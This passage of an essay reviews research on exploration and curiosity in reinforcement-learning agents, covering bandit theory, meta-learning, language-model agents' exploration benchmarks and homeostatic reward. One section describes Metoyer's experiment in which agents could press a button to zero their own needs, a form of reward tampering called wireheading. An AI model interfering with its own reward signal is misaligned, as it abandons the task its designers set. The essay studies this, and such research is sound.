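With a discount factor of 0.9, the index is 0.83, even though the well has water on only half the days on average. So the animal should try the well unless the spring has water on more than 83 per cent of days. An animal with a discount factor below 0.4 should never leave a spring that has water on 60 per cent of days.

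The whole gap between 0.83 and 0.5 follows from the value of water, but it looks just like a curiosity bonus for the unfamiliar place. An observer who saw the animal walk to the well couldn't tell whether its designer had added such a bonus. The observer could tell only where the information had no use, for example beside a spring that never failed.

An agent that explores only for reward and a curious one would also stop exploring at different points. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that an agent playing a two-armed bandit optimally may abandon the better arm for good after a run of bad luck, because it expects another try to lose more reward than it gains. It then has no reason to find out that it chose the wrong arm.

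Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, used this dependence on later opportunities to train agents. They argue that exploring is useful only because an agent will meet similar situations again, and that without such retries it should simply take the action it currently believes is best. They therefore score a policy by the best result of several tries instead of by a single result. In one of their examples, exactly one of two arms pays, and there is a 75 per cent chance that it is the first. An agent with one try should always choose the first arm. If the best of two tries counts, it does better to pick the first arm three quarters of the time, which raises its expected score from 0.75 to about 0.81. In another example, the policy never tries an uncertain arm whose highest possible payoff is below that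 of a certain one, because trying it could not improve the best result.

Agents trained on MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, with no bonus for exploring scored higher and behaved more variably than agents trained by a standard method that adds a bonus for varied actions. On Craftax, a larger survival game, the two methods did about equally well. But the method without a bonus counts only the best of several tries, so failed tries carry no penalty. This suits video games better than living animals, because an animal that dies of thirst at a dry well can't try again.

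### Why exact planning is impossible in large worlds

In principle, an agent could explore exactly the right amount by considering every possible sequence of actions and findings, working out what it would believe after each, and choosing the plan with the highest expected reward. Such an agent is called Bayes-optimal, after Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. It needs no separate motive to explore, because the expected reward of each plan already includes the value of what it might learn.

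This is impossible except in very small problems because there are too many sequences. With four possible actions and two possible findings after each, there are 8 histories after one step and more than a billion after ten. The number of possible worlds grows as fast. The mice's labyrinth had 64 dead ends, and if each might or might not contain water, there are about 18 billion billion mazes to consider. The Gittins index avoids the problem only if the options are independent and don't change while unused, so it doesn't work for wells that dry up or recover while unused.

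Rewarding the agent for learning doesn't avoid this problem. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) define the ideal curiosity bonus as how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment. To compute this, the agent must infer which of many possible environments it is in, which is also intractable in general. The usual substitute is to reward surprise, but they prove that surprise exceeds the ideal bonus by exactly the amount of pure randomness in the environment. An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore watch the static on Schmidhuber's television screen. They also show that no reward computed from a finite number of a model's predictions matches the ideal bonus in every environment.

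Working agents use rules of thumb instead. The crudest, ε-greedy, is to act at random a small fraction of the time. The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a margin to each option's estimated reward, and the margin shrinks as the agent tries that option more. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real.

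A Thompson sampler draws one possibility at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. If it gives a well an even chance of being good, it goes there half the time instead of to the spring. It does this even on its last day, when the spring is the better bet and it can't use anything it learns. A rule that is good in general can thus produce exploration that no calculation would recommend in the particular case. An agent too limited to calculate may look curious because its rule is approximate. Whether a superintelligence would need such rules is a separate dispute.

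### Learning how to explore

A designer can also let the agent learn its own rule for exploring through training. In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues and, independently, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks on many related tasks instead of one, an approach now called meta-reinforcement learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes Duan and colleagues' method, RL², as the first landmark among methods that rely on the network's memory, and traces a line from it to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large general-purpose agent.

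In this kind of training, the network attempts the same task several times. Its memory carries over between attempts but resets when a new task begins. At each step it receives its previous action and the reward that followed. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward across all the attempts. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the agent stores everything it learns about a new task in its memory. In a maze, exploring on the first attempt can shorten the second enough to increase the total reward, so training favours agents that explore first.

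These early networks started from random weights, so any exploration they showed had to come from the training. In that respect, they are cleaner evidence than the language models that followed.

### An experiment with no exploration bonus

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions that must hold for an agent trained only for reward to learn to explore. The environment must have recurring structure, so that what the agent learns early is still useful later. The agent must have a memory that spans several attempts. And training must have long-horizon credit assignment, meaning that an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later.

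The researchers used Q-learning to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a language model with about three billion parameters. This method trains a network to predict the reward that each available action will lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. All reward came from the games, with no bonus for novelty, uncertainty or varied behaviour.

The agent played two games, a bandit with three arms and Frozen Lake, in which it tries to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t, so shorter routes earned more. The agent played each bandit or map for a number of episodes that varied at random around an average, and then got a new one. Each bandit episode was a single pull.

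Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent that already knows the best choices gets 1. They then weakened the conditions one at a time.

| What they varied | Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodes before the environment changes | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
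| Memory, in tokens (word fragments) | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |
| Discount factor between episodes | 0.9 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 0 | no appreciable drop | 0.408 |

With 30 episodes per bandit, the agent beat both Thompson sampling (0.614) and ε-greedy (0.499). Rentschler and Roberts don't consider this very significant, since both methods are designed to do well over an unlimited number of pulls and can be improved on when there are only thirty.

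The scores fall as the environment changes more often, as the spring-and-well calculation would predict. But the lowest rows can't show whether the agent explored. If the arms change after every pull, the agent knows nothing about the new ones and no strategy can beat random choice, so it would score near 0 either way. The memory results are similarly ambiguous, because an agent that explores and then forgets scores as badly as one that never explored. The bandit scores also don't rise steadily with memory, and the best one came from 256 tokens, not 1,024. In Frozen Lake, where each episode takes up more of the memory, the agent needed the full 1,024.

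### The bandit result without long-horizon credit

The agent did about as well on the bandit after the discount factor between episodes was set to 0. With that setting, training gave it credit only for the pull it was making, so, like the animal for which only today matters, it should have had no reason to explore.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network trained this way should learn the average payoff of each arm. But other research suggests that the outputs of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can vary erratically with the details of a long input, almost as if drawn at random from a distribution. If its estimates vary more when it has less evidence, then picking the highest estimate amounts to Thompson sampling. When they tested the agent repeatedly on the same arms, each time with different random play already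 in its memory, its early choices differed from test to test and became more uniform as it gained experience. They offer this as support but acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that the agent always pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward. At first all three arms look equally good. The agent pulls one, and if it gets no reward, its estimate for that arm drops below the other two and it switches. An agent that does this will often find a good arm within thirty pulls, even without any scatter in its estimates. The variation between tests doesn't rule this out, because the agent may have been choosing the arm with the highest estimate in each test.

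On either explanation, the bandit task was an easy test of exploration. When every arm looks alike, trying a new one doesn't lower the expected reward. The animal at the spring has to give up an option that looks better to learn about one that looks worse, and an agent that maximized only today's expected reward would never do that. Frozen Lake is closer to the animal's problem because a detour uses up steps, and there the score rose from 0.408 to 0.670 when rewards from later episodes also counted.

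An earlier experiment by the same researchers also suggests that long-horizon credit matters. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake with 20 to 40 episodes per map and a memory that covered many of them, but gave it credit only for rewards in the current episode. This agent avoided the holes but tended to walk the same loop until it ran out of moves. To get good results, they had to force it to make random moves, which they gradually reduced over the first twenty episodes. One remedy they suggested, and later used, was to reward actions for what happens in future episodes. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the model and the training data, but the earlier agent still explored little despite having memory and an environment with recurring structure.

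### Exploration supplied from outside

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from a purely greedy objective. That describes the objective fairly, but the agent had a lot of help.

The researchers ran each game with actions chosen uniformly at random, recorded what happened, and trained the network on the recordings. The agent never had to discover anything during training, because the random player had already pulled every arm and reached the goals by chance. An agent that had to collect its own data couldn't learn that looking into wells leads to reward until it had looked into some.

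The researchers also filled the agent's memory with random play before each test. The agent's early choices were still scattered, which suggests that this play came from other bandits and contained no information about the arms being tested. But if Rentschler and Roberts are right about pseudo-Thompson sampling, differences in that random play made the choices vary, so the exploration without long-horizon credit depended on randomness the researchers had added.

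Llama 3.2 had also been trained on a large amount of human writing before the experiment, including many descriptions of people searching and experimenting. Nobody knows how much that contributed to the result. The networks of 2016 had no such training, so the general claim doesn't depend on it, but Llama's training does weaken this experiment as a test of what reward alone can do.

Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by the reward the agent earned, reasoning that agents which explore find better strategies. They also mapped where the agent spent its time on one Frozen Lake grid. In the first three episodes, it spent 85 per cent of its steps on the starting square and the square next to it, partly because it kept walking into walls, although they describe its early movements as wide exploration. It covered more ground in episodes 4 to 7. On some runs it never found a goal,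 and on others it found one early by luck and stopped exploring.

The result still has value, because the trained agent did much better than random play, which is not the same as a search. Only reward favoured one action over another during training, so the agent must have learned from reward to use its early episodes to do better in later ones. But the designers provided the variation from which reward selected this behaviour.

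### When training for reward increases exploration

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give better evidence that such agents will give up immediate reward for information. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on puzzles and a simulated shopping website. The agent had up to three attempts at each task, and success on a later attempt also earned credit for the earlier ones. In Minesweeper, a puzzle about deducing which squares hide mines, this agent solved 44.1 per cent of boards on its first attempt, while the best conventionally trained agent solved 52 per cent. Within three attempts it had solved 74.4 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent for the conventional agent. Like the animal that spends its first day at the well, it did worse at first and much better later. The shopping results followed the same pattern.

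Part of the gain may have other explanations. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent can see the whole board and has little to discover, but it still improved from 42.4 to 55.9 per cent over three attempts, probably by learning from its mistakes. The researchers also helped the agent by prompting it to write down what had gone wrong and make a new plan after each failure. An agent whose memory contained only these notes did better than one that also kept a record of its moves (80.5 against 74.4 per cent in Minesweeper).

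As one would expect, Minesweeper, with its hidden mines, benefited from a high discount factor between attempts, about 0.9. The other two tasks did best at about 0.6. If later attempts count for too much, the agent has little reason to solve the task on the current attempt.

Training for reward can also suppress exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into three text-based worlds with no task and told them to find out as much as they could in 100 steps. They then measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions that each agent discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent before reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks and 18.8 per cent afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent, and after training it usually stopped exploring much sooner.

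These findings don't contradict those of Jiang and colleagues. The agents that explored less had learned from single attempts, in which nothing they found out could help them next time. Training therefore taught them to go straight for the reward, as the animal with one day goes straight to the spring.

When Ye and colleagues alternated the tasks with sessions that rewarded coverage, the agents explored more and also got better at the tasks. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent when it could look around first. In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks repeated the same action 63 per cent of the time and almost never recovered from an error. Task rewards alone had therefore not taught the agents to explore usefully, but rewarding exploration directly did. This is a practical argument for building in curiosity, even if one cares only about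 the tasks.

### How well language-model agents explore

Most language models have had no special training in exploration, and many settle on an option too early. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one of which was better. The UCB method tried both and then mostly used the better one. The language models settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

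Part of the problem is that the models often don't act on their own correct reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Google's Gemma 2 reasoned correctly about a bandit problem 87 per cent of the time, but in 58 per cent of those cases it then chose the best of the arms it had already tried. Fine-tuning on reward made a smaller version of the model less likely to do this. A bandit offers the same arms repeatedly, so here too the training rewarded agents for exploring.

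Language models also rarely treat anything as unknown. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the arms of a bandit descriptive labels, and the models explored less because the labels suggested which arm was good. The labels improved performance when the suggestion was right and severely harmed it when the suggestion was wrong. A model that takes "fresh spring" to mean fresh water expects to learn nothing by checking, so its failure to explore comes from a fault in its beliefs.

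Language models that reason at length before answering explore better in simple cases. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) distinguishes random exploration from directed exploration, in which the agent favors the options it knows least about. With two options, more reasoning generally meant less random and more directed exploration, and OpenAI's o3-mini showed more directed exploration than people did. With four options whose payoffs kept changing, the models showed much less directed exploration than people did.

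Recent systems still struggle when rules change. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models decisions whose payoffs followed a hidden rule, which changed without warning. Before deciding, the models could test as many made-up cases as they liked. On a scale from 0 for random choice to 100 for perfect choice, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. Scores rose by about 6 points on average when the rule stayed fixed, and by about 9 when the models could also keep the cases they had already decided as evidence.

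Running more tests did not reliably raise scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran the most tests, 113 on average, and scored below Gemini, which ran 88. GPT-6 Luna stopped after 23 and scored 35. Tests did not reduce the score, so by Good's theorem GPT-6 Luna had no reason to stop unless it predicted that more evidence wouldn't change its decisions, and that prediction would have been wrong.

*ExplorationBench* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the best systems. It tests systems in artificial worlds whose rules conflict with ordinary knowledge, so they can't succeed by remembering. The strongest of ten systems learned unfamiliar rules and applied them to new problems, though results varied considerably between runs and further exploration sometimes undid earlier progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 likewise found 89.5 per cent of what there was to find in worlds built by Ye and colleagues.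 Because the researchers had told the systems to explore, these results measure ability and don't show whether a system would explore without being told to.

### Applying the three tests

A calculating agent still explores when its needs are met, as long as its future supply is uncertain. The trained agents are harder to judge by this standard because they have no needs. The nearest equivalent is having found a goal, and some of Rentschler and Roberts's agents stopped exploring once they had found one. Jiang and colleagues ended each run at the first success, so their agents had no chance to keep exploring. Agents that learn in the same way but have simulated bodily needs can be compared more fairly with a fed rat.

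A calculating agent would stop exploring when nothing useful was left to learn, but language models often stop sooner. This is a miscalculation, and it makes them less like curious animals, which tend to explore for too long.

None of these experimenters tested whether an agent would give up reward for useless information, though the test would be easy to run. They could give an agent trained on bandits one last pull, with a choice between an arm that it knows gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and an untried arm that gives one 50 per cent of the time on average. An agent that calculates expected reward would take the familiar arm, since it would have no later pulls in which to use what it learned. If the trained agent often took the untried arm, it would have learned a habit of exploring that persists when exploring is no longer useful. Its designers could then trace that habit back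 to reward, which nobody has managed to do for the monkeys that give up water to learn the result of a gamble early.

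## Agents rewarded only for meeting bodily needs

Designers can give an artificial agent a simulated body and reward it only for keeping that body within healthy limits. They can then see whether it still explores while it is fed and safe. An agent trained to score points in a game always has more points to gain, but this agent's needs can be met, as an animal's thirst can. Once an animal has drunk enough, it gains nothing from more water, and too much would harm it.

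### Reward as a fall in drive

The usual model turns Hull's idea of drive reduction into mathematics. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), describe the body as a list of variables, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with a set point. Drive is the distance of the body from its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present value of the first variable and h₁* its set point, and the numbers m and n shape how deficits add up. When both are 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the amount by which drive falls:

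r = D(before) − D(after)

An animal that is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food has a drive of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it drinks its fill first, its drive falls to 4 and it earns a reward of 1, then eating its fill earns the other 4. If it eats first, it earns 2 and then 3. The total is 5 in either order because the animal starts with a drive of 5 and ends with none. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, while drinking first is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

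Drinking the same 3 units of water gives a reward of 1 when the animal is hungry and 3 once it has eaten. Keramati and Gutkin count this as support for the model, because thirst weakens an animal's efforts to get food and hunger weakens its efforts to get water.

The agent learns from this reward as it would from any other, so it can prepare for needs it does not yet have. Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals do this. Rats shiver at a signal that they are about to be put somewhere cold, although shivering raises their temperature above normal. In the model, an agent that expects to lose 2 degrees does best to warm itself by about 1 degree beforehand, since being 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold is better than being 2 degrees too cold. A fed agent might explore for a similar reason, accepting a small disturbance now to avoid a larger one later.

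### Why a sated agent has little to gain

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts the future. The proof rests on a rearrangement. Every drive after the first enters the sum twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, where it carries an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

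total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow. Since no drive can be negative, the total can never exceed D₀.

For a sated agent, D₀ is zero, so the highest total reward it can get is zero, which it gets by staying exactly at its set points. Suppose it takes a walk that uses 2 units of water and replaces them by drinking ten steps later. It loses 2 units of reward and then regains them, so its total reward without discounting is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the drink is worth only 0.70 when the walk begins, so the total is −1.30. The agent should therefore lie still, as Hull's strict theory predicted.

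But bodies use up their reserves even at rest, and supplies can fail. Exploring while sated can therefore benefit the agent if it makes later deficits smaller. Suppose the agent's spring has a one in five chance of drying up in a hundred steps, and that the agent would then be 10 units short of water for another hundred steps before it found a well. If exploring beforehand would let it find the well in advance, the results are as follows.

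| Discount factor | Cost of the walk | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.30 | less than 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Only the patient agent should go for the walk. But patience stops helping at a discount factor of exactly 1, where only the first and last drive levels count. The agent wouldn't mind a hundred steps of severe thirst as long as it drank in the end, so it would have no reason to look for the well or to avoid the walk. Keramati and Gutkin compare such an agent to a hill walker for whom every climb is cancelled by a later descent. They conclude that discounting is necessary for reward to keep an animal alive.

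The shape of the drive also affects whether the agent explores. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit. An animal 4 units short of food then gets a reward of 16 − 4 = 12 from a certain meal of 2 units. A gamble between 4 units and none gives the same average amount of food, but its reward is either 16 or 0, which averages 8. This risk aversion discourages the agent from relying on an unknown place for its next meal. However, squaring the deficit also makes one severe shortage much worse than several mild ones, which raises the value of knowing about a second well. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the agent has to risk its next meal to explore or can explore between meals.

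Like a traveller looking for tomorrow's breakfast, such an agent explores as a means to an end, and it has to know or learn that exploring reduces later deficits. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the variety in behaviour came from the learning rule, which makes agents choose partly at random. One agent started 30 units from its set point and could raise or lower its internal state by one unit at a time. It wandered at first, but each step away from the set point reduced its reward and became less likely. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Homeostatic reward reduced this agent's wandering, which is desirable if wandering too far is fatal.

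Keramati and Gutkin do not claim to explain curiosity in either paper. In 2011 they warned against extending the model to stimuli without a corresponding regulatory system, such as novelty. In 2014 they named rewards from novelty as a key challenge for future work.

### Movement and foraging

Later researchers combined this reward with deep neural networks, which let agents handle more complex bodies and surroundings. Yoshida (2018) trained agents to survive in simple worlds, where they learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their vital variables stable. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) gave agents low-level control of their movements and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best of the rewards they compared.

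*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), describes simulations from 2024 in which agents learned to move their whole bodies with no reward for moving. An agent can't refill itself from within, so it has to reach food, and it learns to walk as a side effect. The walking therefore derives from the need for food, though an observer who saw only the trained agent might have thought it had a separate urge to move about.

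*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, a preprint, reports the most varied behaviour. Its agents lived in Crafter, a survival game that researchers use as an open-ended environment. Rewarded only according to the state of their bodies, they learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. But each of these skills has an obvious use in keeping a body going, so the result doesn't require a motive to find things out. It would be more revealing to see what an agent does once it is fed, rested and safe in its shelter. If it then dug a tunnel to see where the tunnel led, it would begin to resemble the mice in the labyrinth.

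The environment also affects how far ahead such agents plan. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that minimise the sum of their bodily errors and a penalty for moving, in places where several needs compete. The agents plan ahead when resources are sparse. The penalty gives them a reason not to wander when resources are plentiful.

Having several needs may make an agent explore more than having one. An agent that has found water must keep using it while it looks for food, so thirst and hunger pull it towards different places. In 2023, Dulberg and colleagues extended this idea by giving each need its own learner and letting the learners compete over the next action. Yoshida and colleagues report in their review that this made agents more efficient in complex environments, and according to the Dulberg paper's title, it also helped them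 explore. Such an agent will probably see more of the world than one with a single need, but it is still moving from one need to the next. If all its needs were met at once, the learners would have nothing to compete over.

### The mortal-agent hypothesis

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, propose that a homeostatic agent could develop curiosity-like motives by learning. They object that researchers usually build in such motives by hand, for instance by deciding that novelty is good. They argue that living things have one fundamental goal, to avoid death by keeping their internal state within a certain range, and that other goals develop from it. They call homeostasis extrinsic motivation and the motives that develop from it intrinsic.

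Horibe and Yoshida's argument relies on meta-reinforcement learning. This requires a network with memory, which at each step receives an observation, its last action and the reward that followed. They point out that a body already supplies most of this. The outer senses provide the observation, and the sense of one's own movements provides the last action. The inner senses provide the state of the body, and since reward is a change in that state, a network with memory can compute the reward from these signals.

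If so, adding memory to a homeostatic agent might be enough for it to learn how to explore. Horibe and Yoshida also expect the agent to acquire an implicit world model, meaning knowledge of how its surroundings behave that is spread through the network rather than programmed as a separate part. They base this on earlier experiments by Jane Wang and colleagues, in which networks learned by trial and error but then behaved as if they were planning with a model.

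Horibe and Yoshida's paper presents an architecture and a hypothesis but no experiment, so it does not show that mortal agents generate their own motives.

Even a successful agent of this kind might not be curious. Training would favour exploration because it had reduced bodily deficits, so the agent might explore only where it expected to reduce them again. Calling its motivation intrinsic would require evidence that it also explored where this met no bodily need. It might do so if training had given it a general habit of investigating, like that of the dog at the park bins.

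### Yoshida's moving food

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested part of the hypothesis with a small bandit problem. The agent has a single internal variable, its energy, with a set point of 0. It loses 0.05 units of energy at every step and gains 0.12 whenever it eats. If its energy reaches 1 unit above or below the set point, it dies. One of three arms holds food and delivers it on 90 per cent of pulls. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the food moves. The agent can also rest, which avoids a small penalty attached to every other action. Drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and reward is 100 times the fall in drive.

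An agent that never ate would die in about 20 steps. One that pulled the right arm at every step would gain 0.058 units a step on average and die of overeating slightly sooner. To survive the maximum 2,000 steps, an agent has to pull the right arm a little under half the time and find the food again about 20 times.

When an arm that has been giving food gives none, the food has probably not moved, because the right arm fails one time in ten anyway. After two failures in a row, the chance that the food has moved is about even. A sensible agent should therefore try the same arm once or twice more and then look elsewhere. To do this, it must remember which arm it has been pulling and what happened.

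Yoshida gave the agents a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, with their energy level and previous action as inputs. These agents survived much longer than agents that received only their energy level, and in his example, the agent follows the food from arm to arm. The other agents survived only when the food stayed in one place. Agents that received their last four energy readings did better than agents that received one, presumably because reward depends on the difference between two readings.

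The experiment shows that an agent rewarded only for its bodily state can learn to search for food that has moved, and to keep doing so after training. That supports the first part of the mortal-agent hypothesis. The weaker agents failed, but they weren't told which arm they had just pulled, and an agent can't search the arms efficiently without knowing that. Both kinds of agent had the same homeostatic reward, so the difference between them shows the value of that information, not of having a body.

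Yoshida also trained ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agents, which received the reward as an additional input. The agents that had to infer the reward from their energy could do so, but they learned less efficiently in this task.

The task also gives the agent no good reason to explore while its needs are met. Only one of the three arms has food at a time, so while that arm has food, the agent can learn nothing useful from the other two. The agent learned to search when food ran out, but hungry animals do that too, and curiosity isn't needed to explain it. Exploring while sated would be worthwhile only if the task included a second source of food that the agent could discover before the first one failed.

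A year after Horibe and Yoshida's proposal, Yoshida and colleagues were more cautious in their review. They describe homeostatic reward and the usual bonuses for novelty or prediction errors as complementary, and suggest using them together to improve exploration in homeostatic agents. That is sensible engineering, but designers wouldn't need the bonuses if bodily needs reliably produced enough exploration without them.

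### A built-in need to explore

One way to combine the two is to make exploration a need that, like hunger, grows with time and can be satisfied. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, did this in small grid worlds. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent that sees only nearby squares must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent was also rewarded for reaching the goal, so bodily reward was not its only incentive.

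The agent also had three needs. Picking up an object reduced one, opening or closing a door reduced another, and seeing a view that was new in that attempt slightly reduced the third, a need to explore. All three needs grew at every step, and the agent earned reward whenever its drive, the sum of the squared needs, fell.

All 20 agents learned the task when they had needs that grew at a moderate rate, compared with 11 of 20 agents without needs. But two of the needs rewarded the agent for steps toward the goal. To separate this from any effect of recurring needs, Metoyer also trained agents whose needs did not grow back, so that each step was rewarded only once. These agents first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 training steps, compared with 312,000 for the agents whose needs grew back. Metoyer had predicted that recurring needs would speed up learning, but all four registered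 predictions on this point failed.

Metoyer then removed the two helpful needs and kept only the need to explore. When this need grew slowly, 11 of 20 agents learned the task, and when it grew faster, none did. With an ordinary curiosity bonus, which gave a larger reward for views the agent had seen less often in that attempt, 17 of 20 learned it. So even a built-in need to explore may work less well when it is modelled on hunger. However, these results come from two versions of one reward in one small task, and a better-designed need might do better.

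When the needs grew fast, many agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, which relieved one need while the others went unmet. At the fastest rate, their need to explore stayed close to its maximum throughout. Repeating these actions reduced their overall reward, so they had learned badly. In a second task, agents did something similar early in training, but nearly all stopped.

### Agents that can satisfy themselves

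In Metoyer's best-known experiment, some agents could press a button that set all their needs to zero. Of 80 agents with this button, 2 learned to reach the goal in DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the second task, none of the 20 agents with the button succeeded, compared with all 20 without it. Researchers call this kind of interference with one's own reward wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains' reward circuits.

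Under the sated agent's reward formula, the best policy is to use the button and still do the task, so the reward doesn't favor losing interest in the world once needs are met. Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, so the starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The total reward from needs can never exceed that, however often the agent presses the button, so an agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also going to the goal.

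The problem was therefore in the learning. The agents behaved almost at random. They did not come to press the button constantly, and at the slower rate of growth they pressed it less often than chance. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door, and over long attempts they collected more than 90 per cent of the 0.75.

Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full attempt, which keeps its needs low without any skill. Nearly all the reward it detects then comes from the button, and the rare reward for reaching the goal is hard to detect among these small, frequent ones. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 agents to learn the task, while a penalty of 0.01 was enough for only 3.

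A learner can fail to discover a better policy even when it is worth about twice as much. This matters for the origin of curiosity because the advantage of exploring over staying at home would often be far smaller. A patient agent with reliable food may have a good reason to explore, but the benefit is distant and uncertain, while meeting its needs brings small rewards every day. A proof that exploring is the best way for an animal to meet its bodily needs would therefore not show that the animal could learn to explore from those rewards within its lifetime.

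Like the agents with the button, the mice with free food and water could meet their needs with almost no effort, yet they kept going back into the maze. Metoyer's agents also kept moving, but they acted at random and were not looking for anything.

### What a fed agent would do

In theory, a homeostatic agent will explore when its needs are met if it is patient enough and a future shortage is likely enough, but none of these experiments has shown this. Yoshida's agents had nothing to find while their food supply lasted, and the skills learned in Crafter all directly served bodily needs. The clearest positive results are for behaviour prompted by a current need, such as walking to food or searching for it after it has moved.

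Like any calculating agent, a homeostatic one should refuse to give up food or water for information it can't use. The theory allows one possible exception. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate what food will do for the body from its taste, because digestion is too slow to learn from. Animals like saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness makes this estimate too high. Information might have the same effect if finding things out had usually led to food, and a monkey might then give up juice for information it can't use. Nobody has built an agent that does this.

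To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin also had to add a fixed amount, T, to the reward for very palatable foods, regardless of the body's state. The simulated agent then eats past its set point. A similar constant for new information would make a sated agent explore, but that constant would itself be a curiosity bonus.

If nothing useful is left to learn, a homeostatic agent should stop exploring too. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. When the water stopped, the animals' pecking faded, and so did the simulated agent's. A habit of exploring learned by finding food should fade in the same way. In a world like Yoshida's, where the food keeps moving, the agent would always have something useful to learn, so it would keep exploring. The need to explore in Metoyer's agent keeps growing even after the agent has seen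 everything that could help it reach the goal, but Metoyer built that need in from the start.

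## Reward signals selected for survival

If mice that liked exploring left more descendants, natural selection may have given mice a motive to explore, much as Metoyer gave one to simulated agents. A computer can imitate natural selection by giving simulated animals thousands of different reward functions (rules for turning an animal's situation into reward) and keeping the one whose animals eat best.

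Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried this in small grid worlds in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They distinguish an agent's fitness from its reward. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it ate, and stands for reproductive success. Reward is the signal the agent learns from while it is alive. The agent never finds out its fitness.

### The optimal reward framework

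The method puts one search inside another. In the inner search, an agent learns how to get reward in its own world. The outer search, which stands for evolution, looks for the reward function whose learners end up fittest:

1. Pick a reward function from a fixed set.
2. Draw a world at random from a family of similar worlds, and put a new agent in it that knows nothing about it.
3. Let the agent live for a fixed number of steps, learning only from that reward function.
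4. Score its life by fitness.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in many worlds and average the scores.
6. Do the same for every reward function in the set, and keep the one with the highest average.

In symbols, the optimal reward function is

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with h ~ ⟨A(r), W⟩ and W ~ P

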